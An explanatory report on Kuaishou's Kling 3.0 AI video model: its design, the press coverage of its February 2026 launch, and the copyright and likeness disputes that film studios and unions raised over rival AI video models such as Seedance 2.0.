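# How the film industry and the press reacted to Kuaishou's Kling 3.0 video model

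## What Kling 3.0 is and how it was launched

Kling 3.0 is an AI model that generates video from text, pictures or other video. The Chinese company Kuaishou launched it in early February 2026. It could turn a written description into a clip of up to 15 seconds, with several camera shots, spoken dialogue and characters who kept the same face and voice throughout. Filmmakers, critics and reporters had only a few days with it before ByteDance, the creator of TikTok, released a rival called Seedance 2.0. Much of the alarm that month was about Seedance 2.0.

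### Kuaishou and Kling

Kuaishou, a Beijing company founded in 2011, runs a popular short-video and live-streaming app. *Kuaishou beats estimates as Kling AI video generator's revenue jumps 300%* (Feng, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was 33.7 billion yuan, or about $5 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. Kling brought in 650 million yuan of that, or around 2%, which was more than four times its revenue a year earlier. Kling has had its own outside investors since July 2026, though Kuaishou still holds the majority.

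Kuaishou released the first version of Kling in June 2024 as a public test inside KuaiYing, its video-editing app. Version 2.0 followed in April 2025. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Video generation AI creating new niche* (2025) reported that by that summer the company was describing Kling as future infrastructure for video creation and pointing to customers in advertising, film, television, animation and games. When version 3.0 arrived, Kuaishou's *Kling AI Launches 3.0 Model* (2026) gave the totals to date as more than 60 million creators, 600 million videos and 30,000 business clients. That is about ten videos per creator over some twenty months, which suggests that most creators were trying the tool out or using it occasionally.

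### How a video model makes a clip

Kuaishou had not released technical documentation for Kling 3.0 when it announced the model. The closest thing is *Kling-Omni* (Chen, Ci, Du and colleagues, December 2025), the Kling team's report on the model's predecessor, Kling O1. O1 became one of the two video models in the 3.0 series, so its general design probably carried over, though the details may not have.

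Kling is a diffusion model. In training, such a model receives real videos with random noise added and learns to remove it. To generate a video, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided at each step by the user's request, until a coherent sequence of images remains. MIT's *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds* explains that diffusion systems of this kind work on the whole sequence at once instead of producing one frame after another. This helps a face in the last second match the face in the first, but it also makes generation slow.

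In O1 the work passes through three components:

1. A prompt enhancer, which is a language model that can also read images, rewrites the user's request. It fills in what the request leaves vague and brings the wording closer to the descriptions in the training data.
2. The generator carries out the noise removal. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and it handles words and images in one shared numerical form, so that a reference photograph can guide the result in the same way as a sentence.
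3. A super-resolution module takes the generator's low-resolution output and adds fine detail.

The software therefore adds some of what appears on screen when it rewrites the user's prompt, before it generates any images. It has to fill in more of the scene when the prompt is one short sentence than when it is a page long.

Chen and colleagues used human preferences in training the model. They had it produce several clips from the same request, each from different starting noise. People picked out better and worse versions, and the team trained the model towards the better ones, focusing mainly on motion and on whether the image stayed coherent. Because the starting noise varies, the same prompt gives a different clip each time, so a user who dislikes the first result can try again. To reduce the computation for each attempt, the team trained a faster version of the model that needs 10 passes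 through the network per clip instead of 150.

The team filtered footage with abrupt scene changes out of the training data so that the model would not learn unnatural jumps. Version 3.0, however, cuts from shot to shot on purpose, and the report on O1 does not explain how Kuaishou taught it to do so.

### What version 3.0 added

The series contained two video models and two still-image models. Video 3.0 replaced Kling 2.6, and Video 3.0 Omni replaced O1, with more emphasis on working from reference material. A feature table in Kling AI's *Kling VIDEO 3.0 Model User Guide* (2026) shows that 2.6 already had some of the features in the launch publicity. Version 2.6 could animate a picture, and it had native audio, which is speech and sound generated together with the image. Kuaishou told investors in March 2026 that 2.6 could produce voices, action sounds and background noise in a single process.

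The main new feature was multi-shot video, in which a single generated clip contains several shots with cuts between them. Neither Kling 2.6 nor Kling O1 offered this. Users could also choose any clip length from 3 to 15 seconds, which left room for several shots.

Version 3.0 also improved character consistency, which means keeping a person's face, clothes and voice the same from shot to shot. A user first builds what Kling calls an element, from either two to four reference pictures or a video of the person, and then binds it to the opening image of a clip. ForkLog's *Sora rival masters complex video editing* (2026) reported that three seconds of speech were enough to extract a voice, and that a video of three to eight seconds could supply a character's main features. Because so little material is needed, the feature is as convenient for someone who wants to copy an actor's likeness (a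 recognisable face, body or voice) without asking as it is for a director with a willing actor.

Kling 3.0 could generate dialogue in Chinese, English, Japanese, Korean and Spanish, switch between these languages within a scene, and reproduce a range of accents and Chinese dialects. It translated lines in any other language into English. In scenes with three or more people, users could specify who says each line, which Kling AI lists as missing from 2.6. The company also promised legible text on signs and products, with online advertising in mind.

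### A dialogue scene, and whose work it replaces

One demonstration in the guide is a conversation on the terrace of a European villa. The user supplies a picture and a prompt of roughly 130 words. A young woman swirls a glass of juice, looks towards the woods and says the trees will turn yellow in a month. The man opposite lowers his head and answers that they will be green again next summer. She turns to him, smiles and asks whether he is always so optimistic or only about summer. He looks up and says he is only optimistic about summers with her.

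The prompt settles a good deal, but a film crew would recognise many open questions in it.

| Part of the scene | What the user specifies | What falls to the model | Who normally does this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | All four lines and their order | Nothing, if it follows the prompt | Screenwriter |
| Performance | Glances, a smile, a lowered head | Pace, pauses, expressions between the lines | Director and actors |
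| Setting and clothes | Terrace, tablecloth, each person's outfit | Anything the picture and text do not cover | Production and costume designers |
| Camera | A zoom at the start, a close-up of the man | Angles and movement elsewhere, framing of the last two lines | Director, cinematographer and camera operator |
| Cutting | The order of events | The moment of each cut, and whose face is on screen | Editor |
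| Sound | Who speaks each line | Voices, lip movements, background noise | Actors, sound recordist and sound editor |

For the woman's question, the prompt specifies a turn of the head and a smile but no framing. The model could stay close on her face, cut to a wide shot of the couple, or hold on the man while her voice comes from off screen, and each choice would make a different scene. A director or editor would choose the last so that the audience could watch him work out his answer. In Kling's Multi-Shot setting, the model makes this choice. It may also treat the whole conversation as a single shot if that seems to suit the description better.

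Users who want to make that choice themselves can switch to Custom Multi-Shot and set the number of shots and the length and content of each. An example in the guide, by the filmmaker Dave Clark, one of the company's creative partners, shows a man driving a truck. The shots are his profile, his face from the front, his hands on the wheel, and then a worn photograph of a child on the passenger seat. Clark did the director's planning and much of the editor's, and the model replaces the crew and the performer.

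In both settings the result is one finished clip. A crew on location would usually film the terrace conversation from several positions and give the editor all of that footage to build the scene. An editor who dislikes a cut in a Kling clip has no other angle to use and must generate one. Kling AI's *All You Need to Know About Kling VIDEO 3.0* (2026) claims that the system in effect takes over the editor's role. This is true in the narrow sense that the software places the cuts within a clip of up to 15 seconds. A two-minute scene would still take at least eight clips, and someone would have to choose them, join them and make the light and voices match. The company also selected its own demonstrations, so they show what the model could do on a good attempt but are little evidence of how it performs on average.

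### Who could use it in February

Kling AI posted the launch slogan, "Everyone a Director", on X on 4 February 2026, but access was limited at first. Kuaishou said in a press release two days later that subscribers to its Ultra plan would have exclusive early access and that the public would follow soon. The Decoder's *Chinese AI video model Kling 3.0 takes another step* noted that there was no date yet for a general release or for an API, which would let other companies build the model into their own software. By 9 February, Kling AI had extended early access to its Pro and Premier plans.

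So in the first days, only paying subscribers, a few reviewers with early access and the company's own partners could judge the model first-hand. Some of the most visible work came from the partners. On 5 February, for instance, Kling AI was promoting a mock documentary by Simon Meyer, another of its creative partners.

Users also paid credits for each second of video they generated. Video at 1080p with sound cost 12 credits a second, or 180 for a full 15-second clip, and retrying the scene would cost the same again. Silent 720p video cost half as much.

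In February, the guide listed only 720p and 1080p for video. The 4K output in the press release applied to the still-image models, but some reports confused the two. Personal View's *Kling 3.0 AI Video Model Introduced*, for example, credited the new video model with native 4K from the start. The 3.0 series gained 4K video on 23 April 2026, as Kling AI (2026) later confirmed. February's assessments of Kling 3.0's picture quality were therefore based on video at 1080p or lower.

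The company uses "native" to mean that the model generates the clip directly at 4K. The usual alternative is to enlarge a finished 720p or 1080p clip with separate software, which Kling AI says often leaves visual errors. The two methods may be less distinct than the word implies, since O1 already had an enlarging stage inside the system. The April announcement gave no technical description of the new mode.

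### Timeline

- **June 2024:** Kuaishou opened the first version of Kling to public testing.
- **December 2025:** The Kling team published its technical report on O1.
- **4 February 2026:** Kling AI announced version 3.0 on X.
- **6 February 2026:** Kuaishou issued its press release, with early access for Ultra subscribers.
- **Days later:** ByteDance released Seedance 2.0.
- **23 April 2026:** Kling AI added native 4K video to the 3.0 series.
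- **28 September 2026:** Some annual subscribers got a preview of a lighter, faster model, Kling 4.0 Flash, as Yang reported in *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0*.
- **15 October 2026:** The full Kling 4.0 came out. It doubled the maximum clip to 30 seconds and aimed at steadier fast motion, according to Eastmoney's *AI影视火爆 可灵Kling 4.0重磅发布* (2026).
- **17 November 2026:** Kuaishou launched a still-image model with 8K output, the subject of TechNode's *Kuaishou launches Kling Image 4.0 with native 8K generation* (2026).

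## How news outlets and the film press reported the launch

Press attention to Kling 3.0 lasted less than a week. Kling AI announced the model on 4 February 2026, and by 10 February reporters were writing about Seedance 2.0. Coverage in between consists mostly of feature lists, often in the company's own wording, and includes almost nobody from the film business. People in film voiced alarm about Seedance later that month, but none of the reports compared here names a filmmaker who was alarmed by Kling 3.0.

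### The first reports

Three of the early stories repeat the claims in one announcement. In a post on X, Kling AI promised "Superb Consistency: Your characters and elements, always locked in" and clips of up to 15 seconds. ForkLog embedded the post in a story that introduced Kling as a rival to Sora, OpenAI's video model. No Film School, a website for filmmakers, reprinted the selling points as a list in *Kling 3.0 Announced As the AI Video Model Slop Wars Continue*. The Decoder, a technology news site, paraphrased them in the same order.

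The Decoder was the most careful of the outlets. It attributed quoted phrases such as "more cinematic visuals" to the company. It also pointed readers to a detailed first-impression video by the YouTube channel Theoretically Media, an outside tester with early access. The story includes no one from a film set or an editing room.

No Film School had the harshest tone. Its writer used the word "slop", a dismissive term for cheap, mass-produced AI content, and asked whether the new model was an advance or "just more marketing wordsoup". The writer described the market for video models as full of money and speculation but perhaps short of users, and complained that outsiders have almost no way to check what the companies train on. Judging from the announcement and online demos, the writer concluded that Kling 3.0 looked about as good as its competitors. The article quoted no filmmakers. The writer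 sounded weary and sympathised with readers who find it exhausting to keep up with the releases, but did not suggest that this one would put them out of work.

Personal View, a site about cameras and film equipment, was much more enthusiastic. On 5 February it reported that "early creator feedback" pointed to far more realistic images, but it didn't name the creators. Access was still very limited, so any such feedback came from a small group that was probably favourable to Kling. Personal View also got the video resolution wrong, which No Film School, despite its mockery, reported correctly.

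### How a press release became a news story

Malaysia's national news agency, Bernama, published the launch announcement twice on the same day, once as a press release and once as news. This shows how company publicity can run as news without being identified as publicity.

Kling AI's parent company, Kuaishou, issued a first press release in Kling AI's name on 5 February through PR Newswire, a paid service for distributing company statements. The newspaper Utusan Malaysia carried it under a PR Newswire heading. On 6 February, Kuaishou issued a second version from Hong Kong in its own name, with its stock codes. Bernama posted that version among its press releases at 11:36 a.m.

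Bernama's business desk published *Kuaishou Launches Kling AI 3.0 Models, Elevating AI Video Creation* (2026) at 4:03 that afternoon. The story is a lightly edited version of that morning's release. It drops "leading" from the description of Kuaishou as "a leading content community and social platform" and corrects "Build upon" to "Built upon". It attributes only the main list of features to a company statement. The figure of 60 million creators, the claim that film and advertising companies were adopting Kling, and the closing verdict that the launch was "a major step forward in AI video creation" all appear without attribution.

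Bernama's closing verdict also comes from the publicity. The agency ends by saying that Kling has evolved from "a simple generation tool to an intelligent creative partner", while Kling AI's own text ends by describing a shift from "a mere generation tool to an intelligent creative partner". Nobody outside Kuaishou appears in the story. Even so, a later reader would see a national news agency reporting, apparently on its own authority, that the film industry was already using Kling. The claim may well be true, but Bernama gave no independent evidence for it.

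Other sites added praise to the company's text. BriefGlance's *Kling AI 3.0 Arrives, Puts Cinematic Control in Everyone's Hands* (2026) is written as a news report with a Beijing dateline. It calls the models "highly anticipated" and "a significant leap forward", but neither phrase appears in Kling AI's release.

### The business press and the arrival of Seedance

Financial reporters covered the launch as news about Kuaishou's shares. Dow Jones reported that the bank Citi had raised its target price, an analyst's estimate of what a share will be worth, usually a year ahead. That estimate depends on the profits the analyst expects and what investors will pay for them, so it would rise if advertisers and hobbyists bought more credits, whatever film crews thought of the model. Kling was still a small part of Kuaishou's revenue, so investors who bought the shares because of it were betting on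 its growth.

Within days, ByteDance was the bigger financial story. Caixin Global's *ByteDance Unveils New AI Video Model, Sparking Rally in Chinese Tech Stocks* (2026), published on 10 February, reported that Seedance 2.0 had caught the attention of entertainment industry leaders, and that there were worries about privacy, copyright and deepfakes (realistic fake pictures or recordings of real people). The attention and the worries concerned ByteDance's model, but the article mentioned Kling as a competitor within a few lines of both, so a hurried reader could easily connect them to Kling.

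In mid-February, the American business channel CNBC included Kling 3.0 and ByteDance's competing Seedance 2.0 in a wider round-up of AI models. It also covered Alibaba's model for robots and new language models from Zhipu and MiniMax. The report was much repeated, and Hwang, a reporter for South Korea's Digital Today, summarised it for Korean readers. The only creator quoted on video was Billy Boman, who was impressed by how easy it had become to make realistic footage. Cliprise's *China's AI Video Week* (2026) has a longer version of the quotation and identifies Boman as the owner of a Stockholm advertising agency and an early tester of ByteDance's model.

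Hwang also mentioned a controversy over Seedance's ability to generate a voice from a portrait, after which some of its features were suspended. The summary includes no comparable controversy about Kling. According to the summary, Kuaishou's shares had risen by more than 50% "recently", but without dates it is unclear how much of the rise followed the launch.

Cliprise, a company that sells access to Kling, Seedance and dozens of other models, gave a less reliable account. It said Kling 3.0 could generate 4K video at 60 frames a second and was available through APIs from the first day. Neither was true at launch. Cliprise also suggested that the Chinese companies had coordinated their release dates, with no evidence beyond the dates themselves.

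### Who was alarmed, and by which model

The clearest case of a film professional expressing fear is in the South Korean daily Kyunghyang Shinmun. Kim (2026), in *"We are finished"···Hollywood feels its livelihood threatened by the 'Sidance shock'*, quoted Rhett Reese, a screenwriter of *Deadpool*, who had shared an AI-generated video and written that "it seems we are finished". The wording is approximate because an AI tool translated the article back into English, which also misspelled Seedance as "Sidance". Reese was reacting to a video made with Seedance 2.0, not Kling 3.0, and the backlash in the article is against ByteDance.

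Television news was vaguer. Știrile ProTV, a Romanian news service, reportedly described concern in the film industry and a contest between the United States and China, but searches in Romanian did not find the report, so this account does not rely on it. ARY News, a national broadcaster in Pakistan, ran a comparable story, *Dor Brothers, Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt AI Video Shakes Hollywood* (2026). It opens with the claim that AI is overtaking Hollywood "with frightening speed" and says that studios, unions and lawmakers must face the future of entertainment. Its main example is a claim by the Dor Brothers, an AI video company in Berlin, to have made a $200 million film in one day. The company had an interest in making that claim, and ARY News noted that sceptics called it hype. The headline's other example, a fight between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt, was a Seedance clip.

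| Report | Date in February | Main claim | People or companies cited | Alarm from the film industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | 4 | Kling 3.0 is a step towards usable footage | Kling AI, a YouTube channel | None reported |
| ForkLog | 5 | Kling 3.0 rivals Sora | Kuaishou | None reported |
| Personal View | 5 | Kling 3.0 brings native 4K and greater realism | Unnamed early users | None reported |
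| Bernama | 6 | Kling 3.0 gives creators more control | Kuaishou | None reported |
| No Film School | Undated, around the launch | Kling 3.0 continues the "Slop Wars" | Kling AI | None reported |
| Caixin Global | 10 | Seedance 2.0 lifts Chinese technology shares | Unnamed industry leaders | Attention to Seedance |
| Hwang | Middle of the month | Chinese companies release a run of AI models | Billy Boman, among others | None reported |
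| Kim | 15 | Hollywood fears for its livelihood | Rhett Reese | Yes, over Seedance |
| ARY News | 17 | AI has overtaken Hollywood | The Dor Brothers | "Hollywood" in general |

Five of these nine reports are about Kling 3.0 alone, and no filmmaker expresses alarm in any of them. Two cover both Kling and Seedance, Kim's is about Seedance, and ARY News's is about AI and Hollywood in general. *Cinematic Sovereignty* (2026), from the Asia Society, a New York institute, also discusses the two Chinese models together, though its subject is American cultural influence.

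The lack of alarm in this coverage is weak evidence that filmmakers were calm about Kling 3.0. Reporters who covered the model in the first days seem to have asked hardly any filmmakers about it. Few people could use it yet, and no clip made with it became as famous as the Cruise and Pitt fight. Some directors or VFX artists may have voiced worries that these outlets missed, but the coverage isn't enough to show that Kling 3.0 itself frightened Hollywood.

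*The Kling AI threat is making Hollywood's biggest studios look obsolete*, an unsigned article online by early March, declared that "Hollywood is terrified" of Kuaishou's tool and that the panic in Los Angeles was "palpable". It is the most alarmed of all the accounts of Kling, but its sources are unnamed creative directors, and readers have no way to check it. Its example of Kling's abilities is a five-second shot, a third of the length that version 3.0 allowed, so the writer may have had an older version in mind.

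The Hollywood newsletter The Ankler published a better-argued warning, apparently about an earlier version of Kling. Its *China's AI Made Slick Memes of Fat U.S. Workers* told the industry that it "Should be Scared" because Kling could swap one actor for another, stage action sequences and build a virtual performer from a single photograph. The newsletter was arguing that Hollywood ought to worry, not reporting that it did.

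By summer, some coverage no longer named the models. A July *Newsday* feature, reproduced by goldberg.art (2026), attributed the Cruise and Pitt clip to an Irish filmmaker using "a Chinese AI model", then quoted another filmmaker, who had told The New York Times that "it's nothing short of terrifying". The passage contains nothing false, but a reader who knew of no Chinese video model except Kling would wrongly associate the fear with Kuaishou.

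### When filmmakers did speak about Kling 3.0

Named filmmakers began to appear in coverage of Kling 3.0 in the spring, mostly at industry events, and their views were favourable. In March the trade magazine Variety reported from FilMart, Hong Kong's film and television market. According to Briefly's summary of that report, *Directable AI Set to Disrupt Film and TV Biz*, discussion there was moving from early adoption to "directable AI", meaning tools that let the user control camera and performance. The headline includes a prediction that the technology will help small Asian film industries compete, so at least part of the film trade saw these features as an opportunity.

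Two months later Screen Daily, another trade publication, covered a Kling AI event at Cannes, where its own French correspondent, Rebecca Leffler, moderated the discussion. The American director Jon Erwin, whose series *House of David* used Kling's tools, told the audience it was a misconception that such tools "somehow create for you". The Chinese animation director Wei Li, who was making the film *Born of the Tide* with Kling AI, also spoke. Both had first-hand experience of the software, which the February reports lacked. But Kling AI's own event was unlikely to include directors who had tried the model and given up, or VFX artists who had lost work to it.

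Screen Daily had run a more openly promotional feature before version 3.0 existed, apparently in autumn 2025. It appeared under the heading "Screen Network", and in it the head of Freepik, a business customer of Kling AI, praised the tool's speed and camera control. The feature also promotes a Kling AI contest for filmmakers and ends with a contact name, as a press release does. Because it appeared in a film trade paper, readers could mistake the customer's testimonial for the industry's opinion.

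### Old announcements with new dates

Company press releases also continued to circulate after the events they announced. Kling AI (2026) distributed a release about the Cannes panel, dated 20 May, through GlobeNewswire. The same text reappeared on 28 May through a different distributor, and a Malaysian news site ran it with the byline "By Kling AI". By 11 June the text had a Beijing dateline, and a third website credited it to The Manila Times. Each version opens with the claim that "a shift is underway in the global film industry". Anyone who found only the June copy would think that a Philippine newspaper had reached that conclusion.

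On 24 June 2026, more than four months after the launch, the website of WBOC, a local American broadcaster, carried a text from Kuaishou in which Kling AI "today announced the launch of its Kling 3.0 models". The opening matches the PR Newswire release of 5 February almost word for word, but the dateline reads "United States" instead of Beijing. The same text had appeared on the site of an American country music station by 16 June.

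Nobody had updated the June text. It still said that Ultra subscribers would get exclusive early access, which had ended within days of the launch, and it still gave 60 million creators as the current total. It also left out April's 4K video upgrade, which Kling AI would have had good reason to mention. The page ends with details of a media contact at Kling AI, the clearest sign that WBOC's newsroom did not write it.

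A vendor had already reported the April update as a launch. When the new resolution arrived, VO3 AI's blog post *Kling 3.0 Just Launched Native 4K Video* said that Kuaishou "has officially released Kling 3.0." A search sorted by date therefore shows Kling 3.0 coming out in February, April and June. Measuring the press reaction by counting such pages would mean counting Kuaishou's own announcement several times.

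## The case that AI video threatens film workers and rights holders

Most of Hollywood's objections to Seedance 2.0 would also apply to Kling 3.0 and any other model that can make the same kind of video. The protesters had different things to lose. Studios own films, actors make a living from their faces and voices, and writers and crews need productions to work on, so a remedy for one group may not help the others.

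### Consent, likeness and lost work

The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major studios, says that ByteDance trained its model on members' films and series without permission. If that is right, ByteDance wronged the studios before anyone used the model. The studios also object to the output, since users can generate characters that Disney or Warner Bros. owns.

Model makers argue that training on existing works is learning, not copying. Midjourney, an American AI image company, has made that defence against Disney and Universal, which sued it in June 2025. According to Bloomberg's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*, Midjourney says that its software picks up patterns and techniques "like any artist" and creates works from scratch. Film students don't need a licence to learn from other people's films, but the studios see Midjourney as a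 competitor because, unlike a student, it can supply millions of customers with new Iron Man scenes. If a court accepted the comparison with an artist, the studios could still sue over a clip that shows Iron Man, but probably not over the training.

Performers can object even to a model that was never trained on their films, because a user can upload an actor's photograph and ask for a new scene without the actor's consent. SAG-AFTRA, an American union of about 160,000 actors, broadcasters and other performers, says that the unauthorised use of voices and likenesses "undercuts the ability of human talent to earn a livelihood". Permission would settle this complaint, since an actor could license a digital double for one film and refuse the next.

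Film workers would still have reason to fear replacement if an AI company licensed every film it trained on and blocked every famous face. A director could use the company's model to generate a battle that would otherwise have employed extras, stunt performers and a VFX team. The leading actor might be synthetic too. Kavan Cardoza, who makes an AI fantasy series for YouTube on his own, says in the Miami Herald's *China-backed AI tool behind fake Brad Pitt fight making Hollywood inroads* that he can't afford Brad Pitt but can probably get a synthetic actor just as good in the future. If that synthetic actor resembles nobody in particular, no real actor has a likeness claim, even if software takes many of their roles.

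The studios are in an awkward position because they both own films and hire crews. The MPA says that copyright "underpins millions of American jobs", and a studio that can't sell its films can't employ anyone. But a studio could license its catalogue to a model maker and use the model to shoot with smaller crews, which would resolve the studio's complaint but not its crews'.

### The protests of February 2026

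On 11 February the Irish filmmaker Ruairí Robinson posted a 15-second clip on X in which Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt appear to fight. "This was a 2 line prompt in seedance 2," he wrote. Newsshooter, a website for camera professionals, reproduced the post. Robinson did not give the prompt's wording or say how many attempts he made, so it is hard to say how typical the clip was.

The screenwriter Rhett Reese reposted the clip with the comment "I hate to say it. It's likely over for us." The Week's *Pitt vs. Cruise* credits his repost with making the clip go viral. Reese later said that one person at a computer would soon be able to make a film indistinguishable from a Hollywood release. Heather Anne Campbell, a writer and producer on *Rick and Morty*, had seen other Seedance clips that week and called them "all just garbage". Her judgment of existing clips doesn't contradict Reese's prediction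 about future ones.

The MPA's chairman, Charles Rivkin, accused ByteDance of using American copyrighted works without permission "on a massive scale" in a single day, and of launching the service without meaningful safeguards. *MPA's Rivkin calls out ByteDance infringement* (Mann, 2026) reported the accusation on 13 February. The Business Journal (2026) dates the statement to the Tuesday of that week, which would be 10 February, a day before Robinson's post. Most accounts put the clip first, but if that date is correct, the clip drew wide attention to a dispute that had already started.

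SAG-AFTRA said in a statement on Friday 13 February that it stood with the studios and that Seedance 2.0 "disregards law, ethics, industry standards and basic principles of consent".

By then users had also generated new endings for *Game of Thrones* and fights between Superman and the Marvel villain Thanos. The studios began sending cease-and-desist letters, which usually threaten a lawsuit but do not start one. Disney wrote first, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026), and objected to the use of recognisable elements of Marvel and *Star Wars*. Paramount, Warner Bros., Netflix and Sony followed.

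*Hollywood studios escalate dispute over ByteDance's 'pervasive copyright infringement'*, a Los Angeles Times report by Davies, quotes some of the wording. Disney wrote of a "virtual smash-and-grab", and Warner Bros. of "a deliberate design choice". Netflix reportedly called Seedance a "high-speed privacy engine", presumably a misprint for "piracy".

On 15 February ByteDance said it respected intellectual property and was strengthening its safeguards against unauthorised use "by users", a phrase that put the responsibility on the people typing the prompts.

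The MPA rejected that in a letter of its own on 20 February, its first cease-and-desist letter to a major AI firm. It argued that ByteDance itself had trained the model on the studios' works, released it without guardrails, and reproduced and distributed the results, making infringement "a feature, not a bug". Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* reports that the MPA included examples and gave the company until 27 February to confirm in writing what steps it had taken.

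The examples are good evidence of what people could make with Seedance, but weaker evidence of what it was trained on. A model that can draw a convincing Thanos was very probably trained on pictures of Thanos, but those could have come from trailers, posters or fan videos rather than the films. A user may also have supplied a reference picture.

### What had come of them by December

The European Commission's helpdesk noted that ByteDance had promised stronger safeguards without explaining what it would change. Meanwhile, the company tried to win over filmmakers. It launched Seedance in the United States in the spring, advertised 100 jobs, signed independent filmmakers and artists, and discussed financing AI films. It threw a caviar party at Cannes. It also gave selected filmmakers free monthly credits and early access to new features in return for feedback.

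Several filmmakers were willing to be named as users or likely users. The director Jason Zada and Steven Schneider, the producer of *Paranormal Activity*, were preparing *Terrarium*, a horror film that would use Seedance. Zada planned to film union actors on a soundstage and then decide which parts to generate. Rupert Wainwright wanted to use the model for a film about Saint Sebastian, shot partly on location in Europe.

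The big studios were more guarded, at least in public. Joel Kuwahara, an animation producer on early seasons of *The Simpsons*, told the Los Angeles Times that many studios had not approved ByteDance's Seedance but let people use it "with a wink and a nod". He named no studio. Amit Jain, the head of the American company Luma, said Disney would never make its next *Snow White* with Seedance, but Luma sells a competing video model. Neither remark shows how much the studios were using Seedance. A director's enthusiasm shows that the February statements did not represent the views of everyone who makes films, but it does not make the training lawful or give Tom Cruise a say in a clip of himself.

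On 17 August the MPA and ByteDance signed a memorandum of understanding on protecting intellectual property in Seedance and in Seedream, ByteDance's image model. The memorandum covers both models' use in TikTok, the video editor CapCut and other products. PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026) says the new protections were reportedly already in Seedance 2.5, which came out in July. TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) reports that the MPA confirmed ByteDance had acted on its feedback.

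It is hard to judge how much the MPA won because, as TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* noted, the two sides gave few specifics. Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) has a fuller version of the announcement, which mentions "strong guardrails" and continued cooperation but not payment for past training or any change to the training data. The MPA therefore won some concessions on output, but its complaint about consent seems to have gone unanswered. SAG-AFTRA did not sign the memorandum, and such guardrails don't help a VFX artist who loses work to a lawful AI clip. None of the studios that sent letters appears to have sued ByteDance over Seedance by December.

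EconoTimes' *ByteDance Gives 20 Global Studios and Directors Access to Seedance 2.5 4K* (2026) reported that in October ByteDance offered a 4K version of Seedance 2.5 to 20 studios and directors worldwide. On 16 November the company opened that version to outside developers. The next day, DoNews' column *进剧组、入片场、登银幕* claimed that leading Hollywood directors were using Seedance on set and in post-production, and that the German director Tom Tykwer was using it to combine live acting with generated images. The column reads like promotion, so the claim about Hollywood needs better evidence.

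In China, the argument over likeness had reached the courts. The actress Zhao Liying reportedly sued Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, and the operator of its short-drama app Hongguo. Short dramas are series made for phones, with episodes of a minute or two. Li (2026), in *Chinese actress Zhao Liying's lawsuit spotlights AI misuse*, reports that viewers had posted clips of AI-generated dramas with characters who looked or sounded like Zhao, and lists five other Chinese actors in similar disputes. Li does not identify the video model used to make the clips. Because Zhao's case is against companies that distribute the dramas, it could matter to Kuaishou, which runs a large video platform as well as Kling.

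### American models did it too

One reply to the February protests is that American companies had already done much the same thing. When OpenAI launched Sora 2 in late 2025, users made videos of SpongeBob SquarePants in a Nazi uniform and Pikachu on a grill. Little more than a week later, according to 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails*, OpenAI was blocking so much that a reporter could not generate a video of Dracula in Paris, though anyone is free to use the character. Unions, studios and talent agencies had jointly pressured OpenAI, and licensing deals followed.

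In *When Pitt Fought Cruise*, Barmack (2026) calls this a cycle of launch, outrage and retreat that Hollywood keeps repeating. Barmack also compares Seedance's launch to a military reconnaissance strike, in which an attacker tests the defences and withdraws. This is only an analogy, and ByteDance's promise of safeguards would look the same if the company had misjudged the reaction.

The Sora episode shows that American companies release models this way too. The studios can also answer a charge of selective outrage, because they went after Midjourney, which is American, before any Chinese company. But the Sora episode does not excuse ByteDance. OpenAI's quick change suggests that a company can block many famous characters within days if it wants to, so ByteDance could probably have done more before launch. And one company's use of films without permission does not entitle another to do the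 same.

The courts have not settled who is responsible for an infringing clip. Midjourney says it can't police tens of millions of users and relies on copyright owners to report problems. In August 2026 it was still trying to narrow the studios' lawsuit, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. It cited a Supreme Court ruling from March that limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. The studios replied that the ruling does not protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement. If Midjourney wins this point, model makers will find it easier to blame their users.

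### What Kling 3.0 learned from

Kuaishou appears never to have published a list of the material it used to train Kling 3.0. Kling's team told Caixin Global (2025) that video models need vast, carefully structured datasets, which are harder to assemble than text datasets. This doesn't identify the source of the data, which could have been licensed, scraped from the internet or filmed for the purpose.

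The best public clue is *Koala-36M* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024), which describes a collection of 36 million training clips that Kuaishou researchers released. The clips average just under 14 seconds and come from the same raw footage as Panda-70M, a set of YouTube clips that researchers at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, had published earlier that year. The Kuaishou researchers cut the footage wherever the scene changed, used a language model to help write a description of about 200 words for each clip, and trained software to score how suitable each clip was for training.

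Eight people rated each sample clip to train the software. They marked down shaky amateur camerawork, subtitles and logos, and preferred good composition and rich detail. The selection therefore favoured professional-looking footage, though this does not show that any of it came from feature films. The paper shows that Kuaishou's researchers were willing to build training data from other people's online videos, but not that Kling 3.0 was trained on this collection.

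YouTube creators are now suing over that practice. In *Ted Entertainment Inc. v. Snap* (2026), plaintiffs including a golf channel with more than 130,000 subscribers accuse Snap of training AI on videos scraped from YouTube. Windows Report's *YouTube Creators Sue Snap Over Alleged AI Training Using Their Videos* adds that, according to the plaintiffs, Snap used datasets meant only for academic research, and that Nvidia, Meta and ByteDance face similar suits. In a separate *Class Action Complaint* about Sora, the plaintiffs allege "on information and belief" that their videos were in the training data, which means they think this is true but have not yet proved it. Anyone suing Kuaishou would have the same difficulty proving which videos it used.

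Customers are another, better documented source of training data. Under Kling AI's *Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 21 April, the company may train its models on whatever users upload. Users can email the company to withdraw permission to use their material. A director who uploads pictures of an actor to keep a character consistent may also be providing training material, which the actor may not have agreed to when agreeing to appear in the film.

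### What Kling AI blocks

Complaints about likeness carry over to Kling 3.0 more directly than complaints about training, because the model is advertised as able to copy a face and voice from uploaded material. A filter that blocks actors' names would not stop someone who uploads a photograph, so the company would have to recognise the face or check for consent.

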